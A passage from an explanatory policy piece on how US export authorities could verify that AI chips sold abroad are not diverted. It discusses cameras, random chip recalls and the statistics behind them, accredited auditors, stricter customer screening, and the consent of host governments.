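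Cameras would cost less still. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses cameras in tamper-proof housings, and UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to watch missile test stands. For chips, each camera would have a cryptographic certificate to show which device the pictures came from, and would be in view of another camera. Software could still replace the live picture with an artificial one. In a walkthrough, where staff carry the camera, the auditor can make this harder by asking them to hold up a code or open a particular server.

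Avellar and Grunewald warn that the International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret weapons programme because it relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities. The comparison applies only partly to chips, because a camera at a declared site can reveal that chips are missing, whereas cameras at Iraq's declared sites could not detect work hidden elsewhere.

### Recalling chips at random

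A random return request gives the buyer a day or two to send selected chips to a US embassy or trade office, so the inspector doesn't have to travel to see them.

A small sample is enough to find a large diversion. If a fraction f of a buyer's chips is missing and BIS recalls n of them at random, the chance that at least one missing chip is on the list is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10% of a buyer's chips are missing and 20 are recalled at random, the chance that the recall includes at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. This chance hardly depends on how many chips the buyer has, so recalling 20 would work about as well for a buyer with 100,000 chips as for one with 2,000. If about 37% of Megaspeed's chips had left its sites, as Bloomberg's figures suggest, a recall of just five would have had a 90% chance of including one of them.

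Small diversions are much harder to find. If 1% of the chips are missing, recalling 20 gives BIS only an 18% chance of finding at least one missing, and it would need to recall about 210 to raise that to 88%. Chips also break, and a single missing one might be an honest loss, so BIS would probably want to see two or three missing before it accused anyone.

Inspectors have to draw the sample from a list of what the buyer should have. An inspector who picks 20 machines from those in the room will find all 20, even if others are missing. The count in Super Micro's audit had this weakness. The proposal therefore depends on the same registry as the signal-delay checks. Keeping the registry accurate after resales abroad would require help from resellers and foreign governments, which Avellar and Grunewald concede may not be feasible everywhere.

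A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler with a cooperative customer could get a chip back within a 48-hour deadline. A 24-hour deadline would make this harder, as would requiring an established courier to collect the chip at the declared site. The smuggler would also have to persuade Chinese customers to remove particular chips from running servers whenever BIS asked, and few would put up with that for long. The embassy could catch a substitute chip with a forged serial number by checking its cryptographic signature.

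Honest owners would lose little, because data centres already swap out faulty chips and BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock. If each request put a whole $250,000 server out of use for a week, and servers last about four years, 20 requests would cost the owner roughly $24,000 in lost use. The embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few countries, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

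Return requests are most useful for chips in storage or at air-gapped sites, which a timing check cannot reach.

### Private auditors and stricter customer checks

Even with $450 million, BIS could not do all of this itself. Avellar and Grunewald want it to accredit private auditors to inspect sites and review sellers' paperwork, but no such system exists yet. Auditors could also bring local knowledge that an officer covering several countries may lack, such as how to read a Malaysian company register.

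Whoever pays an auditor can choose an agreeable one, as Chang allegedly did for the visit to Company-1. It would be safer if BIS assigned auditors and repeated some of their inspections. If it rechecked one site in ten, an auditor who had approved 20 bad sites would have an 88% chance of being caught, by the same calculation as for the recalled chips.

Stricter customer checks would require sellers to find out, before a high-risk sale, who ultimately owns the buyer, who its directors are and where the machines will run. Sellers would also have to screen all of them against the government's lists and sign a form for BIS. BIS would compare the forms with export filings to find large customers for whom no one had sent a form.

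These checks would probably have caught cruder fronts such as Janford Realtor and Hao Global, but Company-1 was a more plausible buyer and might well have passed. For this reason, Avellar and Grunewald rate the simplest check, comparing the declared use with the customer's line of business, as low in effectiveness.

Screening also depends on up-to-date lists. Warren's letter says that BIS added nobody to the Entity List between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026, after adding 465 entries in fiscal 2023. A seller can screen a customer correctly and find nothing because BIS has not listed it yet.

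### What buyers and host governments can refuse

Operators that follow the rules may still dislike these checks. A floor plan and inventory could show competitors how much capacity an operator has, and a BIS database holding thousands of them would be an attractive target for hackers. Banks and public agencies that rent computing often have rules about who may enter the building. Unlike unannounced visits, customer checks and timing signals avoid most of these problems.

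BIS cannot inspect companies abroad without the host government's cooperation. In China, the commerce ministry has to arrange the visits, and long delays used to leave BIS with a backlog. BIS then changed its rules so that a company could be added to the Entity List if its government kept delaying a check. Checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, and BIS credits the rule with clearing the backlog. The end of China's pandemic restrictions in the same period must have helped too.

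A gentler option for BIS in the five countries where chips now need licences is to make consent to short-notice visits and return requests a condition of the licence, so that the buyer agrees before it gets any chips. The host government would still have to let the inspectors in. Malaysia, which has asked Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia's chips, might accept joint visits more readily than American ones, since its own officials would see what is in the racks.
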